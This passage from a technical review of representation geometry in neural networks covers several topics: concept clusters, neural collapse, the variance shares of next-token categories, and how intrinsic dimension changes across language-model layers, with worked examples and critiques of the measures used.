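The lobes also matched the geometry of the features. Li and colleagues clustered the same features by cosine similarity and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes, using adjusted mutual information. The score was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction also did better than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations. With 16,000 features, even a weak match would be many standard deviations above chance, so these figures rule out coincidence but don't show that the match is close. Li and colleagues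 do not explain why the lobes form, and part of the cause may be how the autoencoder learns its dictionary.

A group of features could also describe a category that no single direction captures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) discusses features that vary together continuously and form one geometric object. On this view, it would be natural to compare a category manifold with the whole group rather than with a single feature.

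### Choices that create or hide clusters

The distance measure determines which points count as neighbours. Euclidean distance puts (1,0) closer to (0,1) than to (10,0), while cosine similarity treats (1,0) and (10,0) as identical because it ignores length. Doimo and colleagues used Euclidean distance but recorded the hidden states just after normalisation, which removes most differences in length. For features, the choice of co-occurrence measure also matters. Li and colleagues tried five measures. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five, but the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables) matched the geometry best.

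Giving k-means the human number of categories, as Shani and colleagues did, is reasonable for a comparison, but it means that the models did not have to reveal how many categories there are. Density-peak clustering finds the number itself, but the result depends on $Z$. For Llama 3 8B, Doimo and colleagues report these adjusted Rand indices with the subjects, with the number of clusters in brackets:

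| Condition | $Z=0$ | $Z=1.6$ | $Z=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 0.72 (110) | 0.82 (77) | 0.81 (57) |
| No examples | 0.28 (70) | 0.15 (34) | 0.02 (13) |
| Fine-tuned, no examples | 0.35 (69) | 0.23 (34) | 0.05 (17) |

The five-example clusters are stable, whatever their cause. The others nearly vanish under a strict threshold, and at $Z=4$ a single zero-shot cluster mixes 47 of the 57 subjects. A researcher who used only $Z=4$ would conclude that the zero-shot model doesn't group questions by subject. Density estimates also become unreliable above roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, and this study estimated dimensions as high as 22.

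A few directions with large variance can hide clusters by dominating the distances between points. Li and colleagues looked for consistent relations between concepts in Gemma-2-2b, such as the step from a country to its capital. They clustered the differences between pairs of feature directions but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's hidden states for pairs of words with known relations. In the earliest layer, the direction with the most variance mainly encoded word length, so the difference between "Switzerland" and "Bern" partly reflected how much longer the first word is.

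They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most relative to their internal spread. The relations then formed tight clusters. But this method uses the labels, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions, it can find directions that separate even random groups. These clusters are therefore weaker evidence than clusters found without labels. Mathewson's correction carries less risk because it removes the directions of largest variance, which requires no concept labels. Removing one direction lowered the average similarity between translations from 0.72 to 0.59, and removing up to ten lowered it only to 0.56. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

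The wording around a word can matter as much as the algorithm. In Mathewson's study, putting words in an English sentence removed most of the variance due to language, so an algorithm could group the same words by language without the sentence and by concept with it. Shani and colleagues tried eight templates on eight models, including "A typical {word} would be" and "Examples of {word} include", and chose "This is a {word}." because its results were consistent across models. Two of the eight templates are equivalent for decoders because they differ only by a space at the end, which cannot affect a decoder's hidden states at the word.

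## How much variation lies between categories

The share of variance that lies between categories affects what methods that don't use labels can find, because clustering by distance tends to miss a category that accounts for little of the variance. In image classifiers, this share can approach 100%. Researchers who looked for the same pattern in language models found a much smaller share.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

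Developers often keep training an image classifier after it labels every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured last-layer vectors in this phase across three types of network and seven datasets. The vectors of each class moved closer together until they almost matched their average, or centroid. The centroids became equally far from the overall average, with equal angles between them, so three centroids form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For $C$ classes, the cosine between any two centroids, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can have at once. The weights that score each class also lined up with its centroid, so the network in effect picked the class with the nearest centroid.

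Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points during the late phase, and they suggest that the symmetric arrangement helps the network generalise. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes this connection, reporting that collapse on the training pictures does not carry over to test pictures and that, in several settings, more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance.

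### The search for collapse in language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class per token in the vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that it meets none of the four conditions under which collapse normally occurs. There are far more classes than dimensions, some classes are much more common than others, training stops long before the error reaches zero, and the same context can precede different tokens. In their data, for example, about a quarter of the stories that open with "Once upon a time" don't continue with a comma.

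Among 230 small models with 3.4 to 205 million weights, all trained on simple children's stories, larger models and those trained longer had less variability within each class. Lower variability went with better predictions on new text. The class centroids also spread out more evenly. But collapse was never complete, and the scoring weights did not line up with the centroids as they do in image classifiers.

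The trend with size is less certain than it looks, because of how Wu and Papyan measured variability. For two classes with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and centroids $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they computed

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^4}.$$

If every hidden state doubles in length, the numerator grows by a factor of 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter although the arrangement has the same shape. Abrahao used a measure with the same flaw in an earlier version of his paper and reported a 145-fold improvement with model size. A factor of 64 in that improvement was the squared ratio of the widths of the largest and smallest models. With the usual squared distance in the denominator, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's centroids lay farther from the average in wider and longer-trained models, so part of their trend could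 have the same cause.

They also trained 21 models of the same size that differed only in the order of the training data, which avoids most of this problem. Among these models, variability within classes accounted for 19% of the differences in prediction quality, which is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.0485$).

### Three sources of variance

Abrahao avoids the problem of units by measuring shares of the total variance. He ran Wikipedia text through 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and recorded hidden states from the second-to-last layer. He grouped the hidden states by the next token in the text and kept the 500 to 560 tokens that occurred at least 50 times.

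For his main results, he averaged the hidden states for each next token and used k-means to sort these averages into ten categories. The categories matched parts of speech only partially, with a score of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a check, he repeated the analysis with parts of speech as the categories and found the same general pattern.

Let $h_i$ be a hidden state and $c(i)$ the token that follows it. Token $c$ has $n_c$ hidden states with average $\mu_c$ and belongs to category $k(c)$. Category $k$ has $N_k$ hidden states with centroid $m_k$, and $\mu$ is the average of all hidden states. The total squared distance from $\mu$ then splits exactly into three parts:

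$$\sum_i \|h_i-\mu\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i \|h_i-\mu_{c(i)}\|^2}_{\text{context within a token}} + \underbrace{\sum_c n_c\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2}_{\text{token identity within a category}} + \underbrace{\sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu\|^2}_{\text{between categories}}.$$

For example, suppose that each hidden state is a single number:

| Next token | Category | Hidden states | Token average | Category centroid |
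|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | −1, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 1, 7 | 4 | 3 |
| ran | 2 | 1, 7 | 4 | 5 |
| sat | 2 | 3, 9 | 6 | 5 |

The overall average is 4. Every hidden state is 3 away from its token average, every token average is 1 away from its category centroid, and both centroids are 1 away from the overall average. Squaring these distances and summing over the eight points gives 72, 8 and 8 for the three parts, or 82%, 9% and 9% of the total.

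Real models have similar shares:

| Model | Context within a token | Token identity within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

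In every model except GPT-2 XL, context accounts for 79–91% of the variance, token identity for 4–13% and categories for 4–12%. Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its centroids lie almost on a single line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. They also changed little when he used much more text and covered about 25,000 tokens, although the category share in GPT-2 Small fell to 3.1%.

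The share of variance between categories depends on how many categories there are. Splitting the ten groups further would move variance from token identity to the categories, until every token was its own category. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the category and token-identity shares add up to between 9% and 21%, and that sum is the largest share any grouping of these next tokens could have.

Sorting hidden states by the next token also keeps the share of variance between tokens low. After "She opened the", a model has the same hidden state whether the text continues with "door" or "letter". Identical or similar hidden states are therefore grouped under different tokens, which pulls the token averages together. Some of the variance within tokens reflects how unpredictable text is, and would remain even in a perfect model.

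Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, instead sorted about 12 million hidden states from versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 by the current token. The share of variation between tokens fell with depth, and the share within tokens rose. This fits the earlier finding from BERT that the hidden states of visible words start out distinct and then take on information from their context. Abrahao's shares describe only a layer near the output, so they don't show how strongly a model's early layers separate the words it has just read.

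### Why the points cannot all coincide

Wu and Papyan treat the remaining spread within a class as incomplete collapse. Abrahao argues that some of this spread is necessary. A category might contain "he" and "she", and the right choice depends on the context. If the hidden states before these words were all identical, the model would give "he" the same probability every time. This argument holds for categories of any size. Abrahao's contribution is to prove a minimum amount of spread, which he calls an information floor, for categories of two tokens.

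Let $u$ be the difference between the output weights for the two tokens, and let $R$ be an upper limit on its length. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model's probability for "he" is $q(h)=\sigma(u\cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over contexts, and let $I$ be the information that the context gives about the choice. The proof has three steps:

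1. Information requires the probability to vary: $\operatorname{Var}(q) \ge \bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
2. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so $\operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h) \ge 16\operatorname{Var}(q)$.
3. The variance along one direction cannot exceed the total variance $D$ within the category, so $R^2 D \ge \operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h)$.

Together they give

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I}{R^2}.$$

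Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so $D$ must be at least $1.47/R^2$. The actual variance of $u\cdot h$ in this example is 4.8, about three times the minimum. In the models Abrahao tested, the median was 21 times the minimum.

He only conjectures a floor of this form for larger categories, and expects it to weaken roughly with the square of the number of tokens, which would make it about 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for 500 tokens than for two. The floor also falls as $R$ grows, because longer output weights can turn a small difference between hidden states into a large difference in probability. So the theorem rules out complete collapse when the choice depends on context, but doesn't explain why context accounts for 80% of the variance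 rather than 20%.

Abrahao's measurements support the narrower claim that the spread of a category's token averages tends to be larger when the context gives more information about which of its tokens comes next. He estimated this information for each category in four models. It correlated positively with the spread for all 16 combinations of model and grouping, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. Total variance within the category showed no consistent relation to this information.

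Both quantities come from the same model, so part of the correlation could be an artifact of that. Abrahao therefore used the information estimated from one model to predict the spread in another, with parts of speech as categories. This worked for all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76. So the link between context-dependent choice and the spread of token averages is well supported in these models, but the theorem does not predict that the spread will appear in that component.

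He also split the models' prediction error into error about the next token's category and error about which token within that category comes next. With ten categories, the second kind made up 59–64% of the total. He sees this as a parallel to the variance shares. But prediction error measures what a model gets wrong, so it doesn't show how much of the variance the model uses in its correct predictions.

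### An average that is always the same

Complete collapse would also put the centroids at equal angles, with an average cosine near $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ categories. Abrahao shows that this average is useless as a test.

Subtracting the average from $K$ centroids leaves vectors $v_1,\ldots,v_K$ that add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero:

$$0=\Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\ne k}v_j\cdot v_k.$$

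If all the vectors have length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$, so the $K(K-1)$ products in the second sum must add up to $-Kr^2$. Their average is $-r^2/(K-1)$, and dividing by $r^2$ gives an average cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, regardless of what the model has learned.

For example, four centroids could lie at (1,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−1,0). Two pairs of categories then coincide, so the arrangement is very different from a regular tetrahedron. Yet the six pairwise cosines are 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron.

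Abrahao made this mistake himself in the earlier version of his paper, where he took an average cosine of −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, as evidence of collapse. Random groupings of the same token averages did equally well or better. Papyan and colleagues avoided this mistake in their work on image classifiers by measuring how much the cosines varied and how far each was from $-1/(C-1)$. In the four-centroid example, the average distance from −1/3 is 0.89, while for a tetrahedron it is 0.

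### Clusters in a cloud without categories

Another common way to argue for category structure is to compare k-means groups with random groups of the same sizes. In Abrahao's data, the k-means groups were 20 to 31 times tighter than the random ones, relative to the distances between groups, and 703 to 865 times tighter with the larger vocabulary. These ratios seem to be very strong evidence that the categories are real.

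He then ran the same comparison on artificial points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real token averages. These points spread in the same directions as the real data but have no linguistic content and no separate groups. The ratios were still 12 to 25, and 458 to 769 with the larger vocabulary, because k-means cuts any elongated cloud of points into compact pieces, and random groups are always much looser. The ratios for the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times those of the Gaussian control.

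This control is strict because a difference between nouns and verbs along some direction increases the variance in that direction, and the Gaussian cloud has the same variance. So the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 is a lower limit on what the models have learned. Untrained models show about a tenth as much category structure, which is further evidence that the trained models have learned something. But Abrahao's k-means groups may be convenient slices of a continuous cloud, and a comparison with shuffled groups alone does not rule that out.

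### Category structure during training

The developers of Pythia published copies of the models from many points in training. Abrahao used these checkpoints to follow the between-category share, with the groups fixed by k-means on the final checkpoint. The share was about 3% for the first 16 training steps. It rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six models it later recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The largest recovered only slightly and Pythia-1B not at all, which Abrahao cannot explain. The models' predictions kept improving throughout. (He excluded a seventh model, Pythia-2.8B, after discovering that the files for all its checkpoints contained the final weights.)

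He repeated the measurement on a model with 1 billion weights from another family, OLMo-2, after fixing four criteria in advance. The share followed a similar course:

| Tokens read in training | Between-category share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| about 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

The results met three of the four criteria, including those for the early peak and the partial recovery. They narrowly missed the fourth, which concerned a ratio of variability within and between groups.

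Applying the final checkpoint's groups to earlier checkpoints could create a false recovery, because late checkpoints resemble the final one and so fit its groups better. Grouping by part of speech avoids this bias. With those groups, the share of variation between categories in OLMo-2 peaked at 12.8%, fell to 5.0% and recovered to 8.4%, so the recovery there is real. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also found non-monotonic changes in Pythia and OLMo, but in overall dimension rather than in categories.

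In small artificial languages, the early structure tends to fade without recovering. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on inputs that combined two colours with four shapes. Each combination had its own label, so the labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape still had similar last-layer vectors. After thousands of passes through the same 800 examples, this similarity weakened and the arrangement moved towards neural collapse. A much simpler model without attention behaved the same way.

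The two studies' conditions differ too much for Abrahao's results to contradict this account, although he says they do. In the colour-and-shape language, every input has one correct label and the models saw each example thousands of times, whereas real text is ambiguous and language models typically see it a few times at most. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for fresh data. In both studies, broad categories appear early and then weaken. The cause of the later recovery has not been established. Abrahao links it to the information floor, but the floor sets a minimum for the spread within categories, so it cannot explain why the share of variation between them rises again.

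### A small share can still matter

Categories can matter to the model even if only 4–12% of the variance lies between them. In the first six-point example, a line separates the categories perfectly although only a seventh of the variance lies between them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) show in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that much smaller differences can preserve categories in a trained network. They merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a classifier on the five labels until its vectors collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones. They used these smaller clusters to reconstruct the original ten labels, then trained a linear classifier on the reconstructed labels. It was right on 93% of test images, about as accurate as a network trained on the real labels.

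That experiment shows that the information survives but not that the network uses it, since the task never required telling airplanes from dogs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on a task that did require both features being studied. Given a list of binary inputs, the networks had to output the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). They learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output, and a plot of the two leading principal directions showed almost no trace of the hard one. The gap narrowed but did not close when the networks were trained on the hard feature first.

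Language models also depend on directions with little variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions in GPT-2's last layer, which account for about 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) explains such results by treating a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance after the third layer, but the output is about equally sensitive to all 768. A large share of the variance therefore doesn't prove importance either, so the 28% in GPT-2 XL does not show that it relies on categories more than the other models do.

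The between-category share also misses part of what a model represents about a category, because a category's centroid captures only what its members have in common on average. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the average hidden state of a word in a given grammatical class, such as "walk" used as a verb, into a part for the word, a part for the class and a remainder specific to the combination. In all six pretrained transformers they tested, the remainder grew across layers and contained information about the class that the shared class part did not.

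## How dimension changes from layer to layer

Researchers usually estimate dimension from the pooled representations of thousands of unrelated passages, so the estimate describes how a layer represents text in general, not how it arranges one category. The estimated dimension typically rises over the early layers, peaks near the middle of the model and then falls. Many studies have found this pattern, but they disagree about what it means.

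### Image and protein networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that the dimension of image classifiers' representations rose at first and then fell towards the output. It was far smaller than the number of units in each layer. A lower dimension in the last hidden layer predicted higher accuracy on new images. The rise and fall did not appear in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels or when dimension was estimated with principal component analysis. The researchers concluded that networks that generalise turn their data into low-dimensional manifolds that need not be flat.

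A classifier has a reason to reduce dimension near its output, since it only has to output the class of each picture. Valeriani and colleagues studied transformers that learn to reconstruct their own input and so must keep more information than a class. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT predicts the next pixel of an image. In three sizes of each, the TwoNN estimate peaked early in the network. The peak was higher in larger models, rising from about 20 to 32 in ESM-2 and from about 25 to 32 in iGPT. In ESM-2 the estimate then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers and rose again at the end. In the two larger iGPT models it dropped to about 22 and then formed a second, shallower peak.

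To find out where these models represent meaning, Valeriani and colleagues counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours shared its label. For proteins, the label was a group of distant evolutionary relatives. About 80% of neighbours matched on the low plateau, but only about 40% did in the last hidden layer. For images, neighbours matched best at about 40% of the network's depth, where the larger models' dimension was lowest. The researchers conclude that meaning is clearest where the dimension is low after its peak. They compare the transformers to autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short description and then rebuild the input from it.

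Their evidence from language was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, the curve of dimension across layers had three peaks and two valleys, and a sentence's neighbours matched its sentiment best in the first valley.

### The curve in language models

Cheng and colleagues made the first detailed study of the curve in language models, using OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took text from a collection of novels, Wikipedia, and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code). They drew 50,000 different 20-token extracts from each source, in five sets of 10,000, and applied GRIDE to the last token's hidden states at every layer. For each model and source, they chose a neighbourhood scale at which the dimension estimate was stable, usually around the 32nd neighbour.

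The estimates were on the order of 10, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The novels gave lower estimates than the other two sources, but the peak began at nearly the same layer. Extracts of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models tested. The peak also appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion weights, and it was higher in the larger ones.

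Other studies have found the same general shape with different models and methods. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, used TwoNN on 100-word passages and found a peak in the middle layers of all six models, which had 7 to 14 billion weights. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dimension rises and then falls in six smaller models. Osman and colleagues varied the neighbourhood scale from 16 to 512 neighbours and the number of different nouns at the end of their texts from 1 to 10,000. The height of the curve changed a lot, but the central peak was relatively stable. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, but they do not question the measurements.

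A related pattern appears inside the feed-forward networks, which make one of the two additions to the hidden state at each layer. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) counts the straight directions needed to describe their activity in 58 models. In 76% of the models, the count relative to the width was higher on average in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds. The trained Qwen2.5-3B showed this pattern, but a randomly initialised version did not. The result supports the importance of the middle layers, but it does not confirm the curve found in the hidden-state studies, which used a different measure and different vectors.

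The evidence for a second peak near the output is weaker. Cheng and colleagues saw one in all five models, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo. Osman and colleagues found that the estimator can create a sharp late peak. Suppose a sample of 10,000 hidden states contains 100 nouns with 100 occurrences each, and the estimator compares the distances from each state to its 50th and 100th nearest neighbours. In the early layers, occurrences of the same noun lie close together. The 50th neighbour is then usually the same noun, but the 100th must be a different one, much farther away. The large ratio between the distances gives a low estimate. In the last layers, the nouns mix, so the ratio shrinks and the estimate jumps.

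Mixed text ends in some very common words and many rare ones, so this effect could also contribute to the late peaks in Cheng and colleagues' data. It does not explain the central peak, which Osman and colleagues found whether the neighbours were all the same noun or different nouns.

### Shuffled text and untrained models

Cheng and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the central peak depends on language. First they shuffled all the tokens in each source and cut the result into 20-token extracts, which kept the frequency of every token but destroyed grammar and meaning. The estimated dimension stayed low at every layer. Since the last tokens of the extracts had the same frequencies as before, a change in lexical diversity cannot explain the difference between shuffled and ordinary text.

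The researchers chose the neighbourhood scale separately for normal and shuffled text, which slightly weakens this comparison. For Llama on Wikipedia, for example, they used 64 for normal text and 16 for shuffled. But doubling or halving the scale for normal text changed the estimates very little, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The other control was to estimate dimension in Pythia over the course of training. The untrained model had no peak. As training went on, the estimates grew at all layers and the curve became more peaked. The peak therefore requires both a trained model and ordinary text, so the architecture alone doesn't cause it. The controls don't show what the model is doing at the peak, because a model can do many things with an ordinary sentence that it can't do with scrambled words, including predicting the next token.

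### Comparing neighbours between layers

Dimension says nothing about which points are close together. Two layers could have the same dimension and arrange the same texts completely differently. Cheng and colleagues compared arrangements with information imbalance, which measures how well the nearest neighbours in one space predict those in another. For $N$ texts represented in spaces $A$ and $B$, it is

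$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

Here $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of text $i$ in space $A$, so the sum includes only each text's nearest neighbour in $A$. The imbalance is the average rank of that neighbour in $B$, divided by $N/2$. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. The imbalance is close to 0 when the nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces, and about 1 when they are unrelated, because the average rank is then about 5,000.

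The measure depends on the direction of the comparison. Let $A$ be the positions of 10,000 houses spread evenly over a square map, and let $B$ be only their north–south coordinates. A house's nearest neighbor on the map is also close to it in the north–south direction, so $\Delta(A\to B)$ is about 0.01. But the house with the most similar north–south coordinate can be anywhere from east to west. On average, about 2,800 houses are nearer on the map, so $\Delta(B\to A)$ is about 0.56. It stays below 1 because the two houses have nearly the same north–south position. The two values differ because $A$ contains the information in $B$ as well as the east–west coordinates, which $B$ lacks.

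In the language models, the imbalance from each layer to the first had a local maximum around the dimension peak, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had often been far apart in the first layer. Some of this change is unavoidable, because the last token's hidden state starts as that token's embedding and must incorporate information from the rest of the text. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This count dipped at the peak, so the arrangement of texts there differed from that in later layers.

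Different models also had similar representations at their peaks, where the information imbalance between their layers was low. It was also low for some pairs of layers outside the peaks, so a shared arrangement does not require high dimension. Of the three alternative measures Cheng and colleagues tried, only linear centred kernel alignment gave interpretable results, and these broadly agreed with information imbalance.

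### Abstraction at the peak or after it

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where a model first forms an abstract description of the text. Their main evidence comes from small neural networks they trained to read properties of a sentence from the hidden state. Two tasks concerned the sentence's surface: its length and which of 1,000 listed words it contained. Accuracy on these fell before or during the peak, although the word task partly recovered afterwards. The other three tasks were to detect two adjacent words or two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random word. Accuracy on these reached or approached its maximum during the peak and then stayed fairly constant.

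Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments showed the same pattern. They reached their final accuracy in the layers where the dimension peaks and kept it in later layers, so the information remains available after the dimension falls.

Many properties of a model change in its middle layers, so two changes can easily coincide without being connected. In OPT, dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models, and accuracy on grammar and meaning also levels off later. This makes a coincidence less likely, but OPT is only one model.

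Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict text better, as measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. An earlier peak went with lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 ($p=0.01$). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, but the correlation of −0.46 was not statistically significant ($p=0.09$). Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three text sources. Each model's peak begins at nearly the same layer for all three sources, so its points are not independent and the evidence for the link with early peaks is weaker than the p-value suggests.

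The abstraction reading seems to contradict Valeriani and colleagues, who found semantic information in the valley. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from methods, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours instead of trained classifiers. The second difference could matter if, for example, one coordinate is 0 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones, while twenty others vary much more for unrelated reasons. A classifier can identify the sentiment from the one coordinate, but the other twenty dominate the distances, so a review's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to have the opposite sentiment as the same one.

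If a later layer shrinks the twenty coordinates, the dimension falls and neighbouring texts begin to share their sentiment, while the classifier's accuracy stays the same. On this account, information about meaning becomes readable where the dimension peaks and determines which texts are close together after the dimension falls. This would fit both sets of results, but testing it requires applying both methods to the same hidden states from the same language models.

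### More complex sentences

Generic text varies in too many ways to show what raises the estimate. Baroni and colleagues therefore compared pairs of English sentence types that differ in one kind of complexity:

| Contrast | Simpler sentence | More complex sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linked or nested clauses | Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering | Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering |
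| Position of the relative clause | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting |
| Ambiguity | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold |

In the last pair, only the mother could have given birth in the simpler sentence, but either person could have in the more complex one. All six models had higher surprisal on the more complex type in every contrast.

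The complex sentences also tended to have a higher TwoNN estimate, but the layers where this gap appeared depended on the type of complexity. For nested clauses, the gap usually opened during or just before the dimension peak for generic text and lasted to the end of the network. For the position of the relative clause, the gap appeared before the peak and then closed or, in four of the six models, reversed. For ambiguity, the gap was small and not tied to any particular stage. A single notion of complexity does not explain all three patterns.

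The reversal may depend on which token the researchers recorded. In "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", the last word belongs to the relative clause, while in the supposedly harder sentence it belongs to the main clause. Baroni and colleagues suggest that a nested clause at the end of a sentence raises the estimated dimension in later layers. In support of this, sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which do not end in a relative clause, did not have a high estimated dimension after the peak.

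The result for nested clauses is strong only when there are several of them. The main experiment used chains of four clauses, although the table shows two. The gap was smaller with three clauses and absent or very modest with two. Word choice probably isn't the cause, since the paired sentences differed only in "and" or "that". The four-clause sentences ended in one of 65 verbs, so a set of 10,000 contained about 150 sentences per verb. By Osman and colleagues' reasoning, TwoNN therefore mostly compared different contexts of the same verb. The higher estimate suggests that the hidden state at the last verb varies in more ways when the earlier clauses affect the meaning of the last clause.

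Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing layers in the generic peak changed the predictions for nested clauses especially often. In Qwen the most sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma the effect was stronger for clauses joined by "and". This test shows that many models need these layers to process nested sentences, but not that they need the high dimension, because removing a layer removes everything else it does.

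### When linear and nonlinear dimension diverge

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, controlled how many independent choices went into each sentence. They wrote a 17-word template with 12 slots, including a nationality, a job, a colour and an animal, and listed 50 words for each slot. In one dataset they filled each slot independently. In others they chose the words for two, three or four adjacent slots together, which left six, four or three independent choices. Every dataset used the same words equally often. They also made a version of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled.

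They measured dimension in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Alongside TwoNN, they used a linear measure, the number of principal directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. The two measures responded differently:

| Change | TwoNN estimate | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| More independent choices | rises | rises |
| Random word order | falls | rises |
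| Wider Pythia model | stays about the same | rises in proportion to the width |

Lee and colleagues propose that nonlinear dimension reflects how a model combines meanings, while linear dimension reflects the variety of word sequences. They measured that variety by the size of each dataset after compression with gzip. In seven of the nine models, the compressed size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with linear dimension. It had no significant correlation with the TwoNN estimate of nonlinear dimension in any model. The TwoNN estimate could still depend on the variety of word sequences despite a correlation near zero, because two opposing effects partly cancelled out. Extra choices raised both the compressed size and the estimate, whereas shuffling raised the compressed size and lowered the estimate.

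The training results support part of the proposal. Early in Pythia's training, more independent choices raised the TwoNN estimate for both normal and shuffled sentences. Around step 1,000, the effect nearly vanished for shuffled sentences but remained for normal ones, and performance on language tasks began to improve at about the same time. Trained models therefore respond differently to variation in sentences that make sense than to variation in shuffled ones. The results don't establish whether the estimate counts units of meaning. The difference between the estimates for the datasets with 12 and 3 independent choices settled at about 25, not 9, but there was no reason to expect an exact match because a choice among 50 words need not correspond to one coordinate.

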